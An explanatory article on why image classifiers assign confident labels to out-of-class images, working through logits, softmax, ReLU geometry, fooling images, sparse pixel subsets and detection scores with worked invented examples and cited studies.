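# Why Image Classifiers Give Confident Labels to Images Outside Their Classes, and What Their Neurons Reveal

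## How a classifier turns an image into a confident label

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected photographs that show a bird feeder but no bird, and four well-known classifiers all labeled them "hummingbird".

Such classifiers are neural networks. Engineers build them by adjusting millions of internal numbers until the network gives the right class for most of a large set of labelled photographs. The usual set is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes. A classifier outputs a probability along with its label, and that probability can be close to 1 even when the picture contains nothing from the list of classes. The feeder photograph is an out-of-class image, meaning it contains no object of the class the classifier assigns to it. The harm from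 such an error depends on how the classifier is used. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives the example of a food-sorting machine that passes foreign material as good product. *Interpreting deep learning output for out-of-distribution detection* (Matuszewski and Sintorn, 2022) raises the concern that a virus classifier could assign a new species, with high confidence, to one of its existing classes.

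### From pixels to logits

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for a colour picture. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by its own weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. In most of the networks discussed here, it then applies a function called ReLU, max(0, *t*), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons in early layers respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour, and neurons in later layers respond to textures, parts of objects and whole objects.

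The last hidden layer, the penultimate layer of the network, holds the final description of the image before the network scores the classes. Anything in the picture that leaves no trace in these activations cannot affect the label. After it comes the output layer, with one output neuron per class. If $h_j$ is the activation of penultimate neuron $j$, the output neuron for class $k$ computes

$$f_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,h_j + b_k$$

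where $w_{kj}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to class $k$ and $b_k$ is the bias of that class. The value $f_k$ is the logit of class $k$. A single product $w_{kj}h_j$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to class $k$, so a logit is a sum of contributions plus a constant. With a positive weight, an active neuron counts towards the class, and with a negative weight it counts against. A neuron that ReLU has set to zero contributes nothing either way. (In some architectures, vision transformers among them, penultimate activations can be negative too, and the sign of a contribution then depends on both factors.)

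Neuhaus and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common type of network for image classification. It has 2,048 neurons in its penultimate layer and 1,000 in its output layer, so the output layer alone has about two million weights.

### From logits to probabilities

Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(f_k)}{\sum_r \exp(f_r)}$$

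The sum in the denominator runs over all the trained classes. The classifier's label is the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is the softmax confidence.

The exponential turns small differences between logits into large ratios between probabilities. The ratio of two probabilities is $p_a/p_b = \exp(f_a - f_b)$, so a lead of 1 between two logits makes one class 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a lead of 5 makes it about 148 times as probable. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Logits of 7, 1.5 and 1.5 give the leading class a probability of 0.992, and so do logits of −1, −6.5 and −6.5, even though three negative values might suggest that the network found none of its patterns. Matuszewski and Sintorn criticize the softmax for discarding the information that every output neuron was near zero or below.

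The probabilities must also sum to 1 over the trained classes. A network trained on 1,000 classes has 1,000 outputs and no output for "none of these." It can come closest by giving every class a probability of 0.001, but ordinary training does not encourage this. The usual training loss for an image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is about 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.008 when $p$ is 0.992. Every training image has a correct class, so the loss always falls as the network puts more probability on that class.

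One remedy is to add an output for "anything else", but it works only to the extent that developers can foresee what will turn up, which they mostly cannot do in an open setting such as driving. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to train a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. When they tested it on the remaining classes, the extra output worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

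Vision-language models, which take an image and written instructions and answer in words, can write "None". *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) reports that they often fail to do so when a prompt offers a batch of labels and none of them fits the image.

### An invented example

The invented numbers below describe a network with four neurons in its penultimate layer, three classes and all biases equal to zero. The last two columns give the neurons' activations for two photographs, one of a feeder without a bird and one of a bird without a feeder.

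| Penultimate neuron | Weight to hummingbird | Weight to bee | Weight to truck | Activation, feeder only | Activation, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red tube | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Petal shape | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Beak | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wheel | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For the feeder, the hummingbird logit is 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. The bee logit is 1.5×1 = 1.5, and the truck logit is 0.5×3 = 1.5. The exponentials of these logits are about 1,096.6, 4.5 and 4.5. Dividing the largest by their sum gives a softmax confidence of 0.992 for "hummingbird".

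For the bird, the hummingbird logit is 1×1 + 3×2 = 7 again. The bee logit is still 1.5 and the truck logit is 0, which gives a confidence of 0.995.

The hummingbird output neuron receives a total of 7 points for both photographs, but 6 of them come from the red-tube neuron in the feeder photograph and from the beak neuron in the bird photograph. The softmax uses only the totals, so the source of the points does not affect its output. The two confidences, 0.992 and 0.995, differ only because red tubes are weakly linked to trucks. The missing beak does not lower the feeder photograph's hummingbird total, because an inactive neuron adds zero. A weight like the 2 from "red tube" to "hummingbird" can arise when many training photographs of hummingbirds include a feeder and few photographs of other classes do.

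In real networks, a single word can't always describe a neuron. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that with 2,048 penultimate-layer neurons for 1,000 classes, some neurons contribute to several classes whose images look quite different.

### Four kinds of out-of-class image

Quite different pictures can end in the same confident label, and an explanation that works for one kind of picture may fail for another.

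Noise and synthetic patterns contain no object. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) presents 17 simple tests of this kind, including plain black, white and grey frames that a broken or covered camera might produce.

Photographs of natural objects from unknown classes are closer to the training data. ImageNet has classes for bagels and sea lions but none for doughnuts or fur seals. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that networks often classify doughnuts as bagels and Galápagos fur seals as sea lions.

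Some scenes, like the birdless feeder, show only what usually accompanies a class. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat these scenes separately from other unknown images. In their example, a network sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. A picture of a boat on water contains no bird but has the background that waterbirds usually appear against.

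Finally, the picture may show an object from another trained class. Neuhaus and colleagues describe photographs of fountains that classifiers label "fireboat", apparently because of the jet of water. The correct label is among the outputs, so an ordinary accuracy test can expose this error. It would miss the feeder error, since every picture in such a test belongs to a trained class.

Most research on this problem is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding from a classifier's outputs or activations whether an input differs in kind from the training data. Images of trained classes don't count as out-of-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues also exclude any image that contains an object from a trained class, even in the background. Krumpl and colleagues photographed over three million small items on an industrial sorting machine and graded unknown images by their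 distance from the training classes. For a network trained on 12 types of wheat, for example, they grade the unknown images as near, far, extreme or synthetic. They tested 22 detection methods and concluded that the problem remains unsolved, even for images far from the training classes.

Establishing that an image is out-of-class takes some care. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several popular test sets and found objects of ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the sample from Places, a set of scenes. In one case, a network had confidently labelled an empty desert road "pole", which was correct because there was a pole beside the road. To avoid counting such answers as errors, they built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images, and checked each one by eye.

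### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers measure how well a score such as softmax confidence separates in-class from out-of-class images mainly with two numbers.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of in-class images that a threshold accepts against the share of out-of-class images it accepts, for every possible threshold. More simply, it is the probability that a random in-class image scores higher than a random out-of-class image (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). Suppose four in-class images have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, and three out-of-class images have 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50. The in-class image scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

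FPR95 is the share of out-of-class images that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of in-class images, so a lower value is better. With twenty in-class images, the threshold must accept nineteen. If that threshold is 0.60 and four out of ten out-of-class images score 0.60 or more, the FPR95 is 40%.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures how confident the classifier was. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave images of typeface characters to a small network trained on handwritten digits. Its average confidence on them was 92%, yet the AUROC was 0.85 because real digits tended to score even higher. For two ImageNet classifiers that Bitterwolf and colleagues compared, the 95% threshold used for FPR95 fell at a confidence of only 0.38, so an out-of-class image could count as accepted without a near-certain label. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet and found an average FPR95 above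 60% for softmax confidence and other scores computed from the logits. This means that the scores separate known from unknown images poorly, but it doesn't mean that 60% of the unknown images received labels as confident as the feeder's 0.992.

The error rate also depends on the kind of out-of-class image. Ming and colleagues trained a network on birds, with 70% of the waterbirds shown on water and 70% of the landbirds on land. A softmax confidence threshold that accepted 95% of in-class images also accepted about 75% of land and water scenes without birds and about 48% of unrelated images (the FPR95).

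### What a neuron-level explanation claims

A neuron-level explanation of a label identifies the neurons that supplied the winning logit and states what they respond to. For the invented feeder, the explanation would be that the label is "hummingbird" because the red-tube neuron contributed 6 of the logit's 7 points.

Anyone with the weights and activations can check part of that, since the contributions in the output layer plus the bias add up exactly to the logit. The name "red tube" is a hypothesis about what makes the neuron active, and it needs evidence from many images. The word "because" adds the causal claim that the label would change without the neuron. This is true in the example, where setting the red-tube activation to zero changes the logits to 1, 1.5 and 0, and the label to "bee" with a confidence of 0.55.

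The softmax compares classes, so a neuron's effect on the winning class's probability also depends on what it adds to the other classes' scores. The petal neuron adds 1 to the "hummingbird" score but 1.5 to the "bee" score, so it reduces the lead of "hummingbird" over "bee" by 0.5.

Neurons in earlier layers affect the logit through the layers in between, so multiplying a weight by an activation no longer gives their contribution. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses integrated gradients instead. This method moves the layer's activations in small steps from a reference value to their actual value, averages the gradient of the class score with respect to each neuron along the way, and multiplies that average by the neuron's total change. At the penultimate layer, the gradient of logit $k$ with respect to $h_j$ is $w_{kj}$ at every step, so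 with a reference value of zero the method gives $w_{kj}h_j$, the contribution already defined.

A heatmap shows which parts of the picture mattered. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes one kind, the saliency map, which takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel, so that bright spots mark pixels where a small change would alter the score most. Grad-CAM, another common method, works on the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse grids that record where in the image each pattern occurs. It weights each map by its average gradient for the class, adds the maps up and keeps the positive values. On the feeder photograph, either method might highlight the tube, but a viewer would still not know whether the colour, the shape or a likeness to a flower mattered.

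In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compare two explanations of a classifier's label for a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker. A heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The researchers then passed the class score backwards through the network and divided it among channels, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. Channels for a red spot and for black eyes were relevant at the head, but the most relevant feature for this label was the dotted texture of the plumage. The researchers chose the channels' names by looking at the image patches for which each channel was most relevant.

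## Why confidence stays high on noise and unrecognisable images

Networks often give random noise a confident label instead of spreading the probabilities evenly across the classes, even though noise contains no tube, petal or beak, nor anything that often appears beside hummingbirds, as the feeder photograph does. Part of the reason follows purely from the mathematics of the function that a ReLU network computes.

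### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's softmax confidence arbitrarily close to 1. Their proof treats an image as a list of numbers $x$, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. Multiplying $x$ by a factor $\alpha$ moves the point along a ray from the origin, which is the all-black image.

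If we fix which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero, the network becomes one affine function, $f(x) = Vx + a$, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A fully connected network with $N$ ReLU neurons has at most $2^N$ such patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Networks with convolutions, skip connections and pooling can be described the same way.

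A ray must eventually enter one region and stay there. There are only finitely many regions, so a ray that kept crossing borders forever would have to return to a region it had left. This is impossible because each region is convex, so the stretch of ray between the two visits would have to lie inside the region as well.

In that last region, the logit of class $k$ along the ray is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

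where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$, and $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ is the sum of its entries times the pixel values. Each logit is now a straight line in $\alpha$. The class with the steepest line overtakes all the others, and its lead over each of them grows without limit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $\exp(f_k)$ gives the confidence in terms of these leads:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} \exp\big(-(f_k - f_l)\big)}$$

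As the leads grow, every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero and $p_k$ tends to 1.

The theorem's one condition is that no two rows of $V$ are identical within a region. If two classes had the same row, their scores would rise at the same rate and the gap between them would stay fixed. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever break it. The word "almost" in the theorem allows for the rare directions in which two different rows happen to give the same slope.

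The invented network from the previous section shows this effect if its earlier layers also have biases of zero. Doubling the brightness of the feeder photograph then doubles every activation, so the logits 7, 1.5 and 1.5 become 14, 3 and 3, and the confidence rises from 0.992 to 0.99997. At half the original brightness the confidence is 0.887, and at a tenth it is 0.46. The label is "hummingbird" at every brightness, but the confidence changes because it depends on how large the activations are as well as on which neurons are active.

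Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident networks, does not help. It divides all logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax, which slows the growth of the top logit's lead over the others by a factor of $T$, but the lead still grows without limit.

Other kinds of classifier behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares the input with stored training images $x_l$ and computes

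$$f_k(x) = \sum_l c_{kl}\,\exp\big(-\gamma\,\lVert x - x_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where $c_{kl}$ is a learned coefficient and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. With $\gamma = 1$, a training image at distance 1 keeps 37% of its influence, and one at distance 3 keeps about 0.01%. Far from all of them, every logit is close to zero and the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. If $r$ is the distance to the nearest training image and $A$ is the largest total difference between two classes' coefficients, every probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

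$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}$$

An RBF unit's activation fades as the input moves away from an example, whereas a ReLU neuron responds to every input on one side of a boundary, and more strongly the further the input lies beyond it.

### Noise that stays within the range of real images

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a ray soon leaves the set of possible images, and Hein and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply directly to images. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything similar happens within the permitted range.

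They found the smallest factor by which random noise had to be multiplied for a network's confidence to reach 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks), 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers). They then clipped the scaled images to the permitted range of pixel values. At a factor of 8.1, clipping turns about 88% of the values in uniform noise into 1, which leaves a mostly white picture with darker specks. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%.

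Their main experiment used less extreme noise. They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random values, then blurred them and stretched their contrast. For a harder test, they searched for the version of each noise image with the highest confidence, changing no value by more than 0.3, and the result still looked like noise.

The table gives the mean softmax confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first was trained in the ordinary way. The second, CEDA, was also trained on noise images, with a penalty for confidence in any class. The third, ACET, was trained with the penalty applied to the image that raised confidence the most, among those a search could find near each noise image.

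| Test images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise optimised for confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The ordinary network was more confident on smoothed noise (0.825) than on photographs of unknown objects from CIFAR-100 (0.764), so its confidence did not fall steadily with distance from the training data. On the optimised noise, its AUROC was 0.035, meaning it was nearly always more confident on the noise than on a real test photograph.

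Networks differ in how confidently they label unoptimised noise. The ordinary MNIST network had a mean confidence of 0.463 on this noise and distinguished it from digits almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. Optimised noise, however, produced a mean confidence of 1.000 in the ordinary networks for all four datasets. This suggests that even networks that are rarely confident on unoptimised noise have regions of high confidence within the range of valid images.

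CEDA lowered the confidence on smoothed noise to 0.100, an even spread across ten classes, but a search near that noise still found noise with a confidence of 0.985. ACET closed most of that gap without reducing accuracy, with a test error of 8.44% compared with 8.87% for ordinary training. The theorem still applies to the ACET networks because they are also ReLU networks. With ACET, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

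### Why the cure for noise did not reach similar objects

ACET left the mean confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs unchanged at 0.764. This is unsurprising because the training penalty applies only to noise images and their neighbours, so the network can satisfy it with any feature that separates blurred noise from photographs. Such a feature does not distinguish photographs of unknown objects from photographs of known ones, since both have the edges, textures and parts of a photograph.

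The rest of the training loss also works against lowering confidence, because it rewards high confidence whenever a truck's wheels and windows appear in a picture of a truck. The buses in CIFAR-100 also have wheels and windows, and a network that lowered its confidence on those features would also become less confident on trucks.

Results from the other datasets fit this account. On the MNIST network, ACET cut mean confidence on pictures of clothing from 0.654 to 0.239, but on handwritten letters, which consist of the same pen strokes as digits, only from 0.821 to 0.752. Hein and colleagues also found confidence harder to reduce when the images were more similar in structure to the training images. On the CIFAR-10 network, mean confidence on house numbers fell surprisingly far, from 0.800 to 0.263. This may be because tightly cropped house numbers have large, smooth areas of colour and so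 resemble blurred noise more than most photographs do, but this is a guess.

An earlier experiment gives more direct evidence that networks learn the look of the negative examples. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced artificial patterns that a network confidently assigned to ImageNet classes, then trained a new network with those patterns as an additional class. They showed the new network 70 pictures that people could recognise as objects, made with the same pattern generator. It had learned the generator's style, so it put 45 of them in the class for artificial patterns, although its training had included no pictures like them.

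### Remedies in the last layer

Later researchers changed how the last layer turns activations into probabilities, so the guarantee no longer depends on which noise images appear in training.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, added an output for "none of these" and gave it a different formula from the others. Their method, PreLoad, computes the extra logit from the squares of the penultimate activations:

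$$f_{K+1} = \sum_j u_j\,h_j^2 + b_{K+1}, \qquad u_j > 0$$

The ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to the activations, while the extra class's logit grows with their square. An ordinary class can reach a confidence of 1 only if its lead over every other output becomes infinite. Its lead over the extra class cannot, because every weight $u_j$ is positive and the squared term therefore outgrows any ordinary logit. For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues proved the stronger result that the extra class wins along almost every ray.

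If every $u_j$ in the invented network is 0.1 and the extra bias is zero, the feeder photograph, with activations of 3 and 1, has an extra logit of 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 1, far below the 7 for "hummingbird". At seven times the brightness, both logits are 49. At ten times, the "hummingbird" logit is 70 and the extra logit is 100, so the label changes to the extra class. The photograph keeps its wrong label at its original brightness, so how well the extra class works on realistic images depends on the weights learned in training. Rashid and colleagues trained the extra output on 300,000 random images from outside the classes.

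One test used far-away inputs made by multiplying noise by 10,000. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 was 100% with ordinary training and 0% with PreLoad. Outlier Exposure, a method that trains for evenly spread probabilities on outside images, also failed completely, with an FPR95 of 100%.

PreLoad had more difficulty rejecting objects similar to those in the training set. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 had to reject CIFAR-100 images, PreLoad reduced the FPR95 from 58.8% to 27.3%. When the datasets were swapped, its FPR95 was 80.5%, no better than the ordinary network's 79.2%. A plain "none" class, trained on the same outside images but without the squared logit, scored 26.5% and 79.4% on these two tests. The squared logit therefore fixed the problem with far-away inputs, while the improvement in rejecting CIFAR-100 images came from the additional training images.

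Another remedy keeps the original classes but makes their scores less extreme. Ordinary training picks a single value for each weight, though many nearby values would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian method keeps a distribution over the weights and averages the resulting predictions. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that, with two classes, a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence below 1 on inputs far from the training data.

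With two classes, one logit is enough: a positive value means one class and a negative value the other. The confidence is $1/(1+\exp(-|z|))$, where an ordinary network would use the logit itself as $z$. The Bayesian version uses, to a good approximation,

$$z = \frac{\mu^\top h}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,h^\top \Sigma\, h}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of penultimate activations, $\mu$ holds the average weights and $\Sigma$ describes their uncertainty. As the activations grow, the numerator grows in proportion, but eventually the denominator does too, so $z$ levels off.

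For a single neuron whose weight has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, the ordinary network has a confidence of 0.88 at an activation of 1, and the Bayesian one has 0.84. As the activation grows, the ordinary network's confidence approaches 1, while the Bayesian network's levels off at 0.96. Raising the variance to 4 lowers this ceiling to 0.83, but it also lowers the confidence at an activation of 1 to 0.78. Kristiadi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in full networks, where a wider weight distribution reduces overconfidence far from the training data but makes the network underconfident on ordinary images.

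A developer can estimate the distribution for a network that has already finished training, and the labels do not change, because $z$ always has the same sign as the original logit. The proof covers only two classes, although Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments with more classes suggested the same result. The guarantee applies as inputs grow in magnitude, so it does not specifically protect against an unknown object of normal brightness.

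### Layer normalisation and transformers

Many newer classifiers fall outside the theorem because they contain layer normalisation. This operation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations for one image and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the activations doesn't change the result. Rashid and colleagues remark that the logits after such a layer stay within bounds, so confidence cannot tend to 1 along a ray. Vision transformers use layer normalisation throughout. ResNets mostly use batch normalisation, which after training divides by constants computed from the training set, so an unusually large input stays large.

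Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a more general result for infinitely wide networks trained to predict a number with squared error. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the outputs grow without limit. With a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the expected output stays within a finite bound for every input. They also fitted small networks to points on a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training points, the standard network's output continued the local trend, while the outputs of the networks with layer normalisation soon flattened out.

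The guaranteed bound on the outputs depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues showed that even weight settings that fit the training data best can still give a network with layer normalisation arbitrarily large outputs. The bound applies to the solution that gradient descent reaches from a random start.

Bounded logits can still produce high confidence. The feeder photograph's logits are finite, and its confidence is 0.992. In a vision transformer, layer normalisation prevents the unlimited growth in logits that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, but the model can still give a confident label to noise or an unknown object.

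In transformers that process text, layer normalisation seems to help limit confidence on ordinary inputs too. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of the language model GPT-2 without it, which became overconfident. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034 from about 0.019 (the paper prints 0.0019, but with an interval of 0.018 to 0.020). The researchers traced part of the change to a few "confidence neurons", which have large weights and affect all logits about equally. When these neurons have large activations, they increase the standard deviation by which layer normalisation divides its inputs, which shrinks the differences between the logits. Without the normalisation, the neurons lost most of their effect, because changing all logits equally does not alter the softmax output. This finding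 is about text models and does not show how vision transformers respond to noise.

### Evolved images that people cannot recognise

Before Hein and colleagues optimised noise, Nguyen and colleagues had used an evolutionary algorithm in a well-known study. The algorithm makes random changes to a set of images and keeps the ones that raise a network's confidence in a class. It produced pictures that people could not recognise but that an ImageNet network classified with at least 99.6% confidence. Networks trained on digits reached 99.99%. Some pictures looked like static and others were regular patterns of lines and shapes. All had pixel values within the permitted range.

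The 99.6% figure comes from selected successes. For the regular patterns, the median confidence on ImageNet was 88.1%, and the algorithm did noticeably worse on dog and cat breeds. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network had seen more cats and dogs than other things, so it may have learned them better. The softmax may also be responsible, because ImageNet has many dog classes and a pattern that raises the logit for "Japanese spaniel" tends to raise the one for "Blenheim spaniel" too, so neither gets a large share of the probability.

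The researchers then tested whether the patterns depended on quirks of one particular network. They trained a second network that differed only in its random starting weights and showed it the images evolved for the first. On average, the two networks agreed on the label for 64.4% of the ImageNet images and 46.0% of the digit images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so this agreement is far above chance, and many of the patterns must contain something that independently trained networks associate with the class. But where the labels matched, the original network was more confident in over 90% of cases.

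Some of the pictures make sense to a person who knows the label. Nguyen and colleagues list a bagel, a strawberry, a computer keyboard and a monarch butterfly among those that resemble their class. So a picture can contain a feature that separates one class from the other 999 while lacking nearly everything else about the object.

Their preferred explanation is that ordinary classifiers are discriminative models, which learn the probability of each class given an image. Such a model divides the whole space of images among the classes, and the region it gives to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. An artificial image deep inside that region, far from any border with another class, gets high confidence however little it resembles the examples. Hein and colleagues proved a precise version of this for regions that stretch to infinity.

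A generative model also estimates how probable an image is, so it could in principle lower its confidence in a label when the image is very improbable. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this idea in 2014 because generative models were then too weak for ImageNet. In 2018, Hein and colleagues cited reports that generative models sometimes assign high probability to images from outside their training classes, so estimating an image's probability is not a reliable safeguard either.

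Training on the fooling images made networks harder to fool on ImageNet but not on digits. When Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of the images to ImageNet as an extra class, the algorithm's median success against the new network fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. With digits, fifteen rounds of evolving new images and retraining did not help, even when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. They suspect that artificial patterns are easier to tell from natural photographs than from digits.

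### When a few pixels are enough

An optimiser produced those images, so one could object that the classifiers were responding to patterns no camera would record. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, avoided this objection by hiding most of the pixels in real photographs and leaving the rest unchanged.

A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps a classifier's confidence above a chosen threshold when an average colour replaces all the others. The search for one removes pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least. For three types of network trained on CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of an image's 1,024 pixels, or about 50 scattered pixels, were enough on average for 99% confidence.

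Four people tried to classify 100 of these images with only 5% of the pixels showing, and got 19.2% right. Guessing would get 10% right, and people get about 94% right on the full photographs. A ResNet-20 trained on full images got 92.5% right, the same as when it saw every pixel. Its accuracy fell to 10% when the visible 5% was chosen at random, so its success depended on which pixels remained.

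All three types of network were slightly more confident on the chosen 5% than on the full images, by between 0.012 and 0.035 on average. One reason this can happen is that the search keeps the pixels that most support the winning class and hides much of the evidence for other classes. In the invented network, for example, the petal neuron adds more to "bee" than to "hummingbird", and hiding the petal shape in the bird photograph leaves the confidence at 0.995.

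Carter and colleagues tested whether the dots carry real information about the class or only trigger a quirk of one network. Dots chosen for one ResNet-18 worked poorly on other networks. That ResNet-18 classified them with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18 reached only 25.8%. When the researchers trained new networks on nothing but such dots, however, accuracy on the dots from test images returned to the level of full photographs, 92.5% for ResNet-20. Networks trained on random 5% subsets reached about 50%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen dots contain statistical patterns that are valid across the dataset.

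A network that had seen the full photograph chose the dots to support its own label, so their arrangement may encode the label in a way that a new network could learn to use. The training result may therefore overstate how much class information a few pixels hold when they haven't been selected this way. This doesn't affect the first finding, that a tiny part of the picture was enough to make the original network nearly certain.

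Results on ImageNet were similar. An Inception v3 network needed on average 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels clustered near the image's borders rather than on the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table. For a traffic light, they were mostly in the sky.

A sufficient subset is not necessarily the evidence the network used to classify the whole image. Carter and colleagues ran two search methods on CIFAR-10 and found different subsets that all met the threshold. A photograph apparently contains many small sets of pixels that are each enough to produce the label on their own. This can happen whenever several groups of contributions to the logits are each large enough to put the class's logit well above the others.

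At every threshold, the number of sufficient pixels was smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, so errors tended to be based on less of the picture. This happened even though the networks were less confident on their mistakes, and lower confidence should normally mean that more pixels are necessary.

Two changes made the sufficient subsets larger. The first was averaging the logits of several separately trained networks. Dots that get a confident label from one network seldom get one from another, so a confident joint decision needs evidence that works for several networks at once. The second was hiding a random 20% of pixels during both training and testing, which prevents a network from relying on any particular few. For ResNet-20, this lowered accuracy on normal test images from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised it from 69.4% to 75.5% on images with blur, noise and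 similar damage. Carter and colleagues also tested a network from earlier work on resistance to adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an image that alter its label. This network still gave confident labels to sparse dots.

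## What the pattern across the output neurons shows

Fifty scattered pixels and a full photograph can both get a confidence of 99%, but their logits may be quite different. The softmax hides some of this difference because it depends only on the gaps between logits. Subtracting 5 from each of the invented feeder photograph's logits of 7, 1.5 and 1.5 gives 2, −3.5 and −3.5, which makes the winning neuron far less active but leaves the confidence at 0.992. A score computed before the softmax can distinguish the scattered pixels from the photograph.

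### Three scores from the same logits

Maximum softmax probability is the usual name for softmax confidence in detection research. The maximum logit is the activation of the winning output neuron. The energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, $\log \sum_r \exp(f_r)$. With each score, a developer chooses a threshold and flags images that score below it.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
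|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.992 | 7 | 7.008 |
| 2, −3.5, −3.5 | 0.992 | 2 | 2.008 |
| 9, 9, 1 | 0.500 | 9 | 9.693 |

The energy score equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability, so any two of the scores determine the third. The maximum softmax probability depends on how far the highest logit is above the others, not on the overall level of the logits. The maximum logit depends only on the top class. The energy score is close to the maximum logit when one class is far ahead, and rises above it when several classes are close to the top. The energy score alone does not show how many classes contributed, since a single logit of 9.693 with the others far below zero would give the same energy as logits of 9, 9 and 1.

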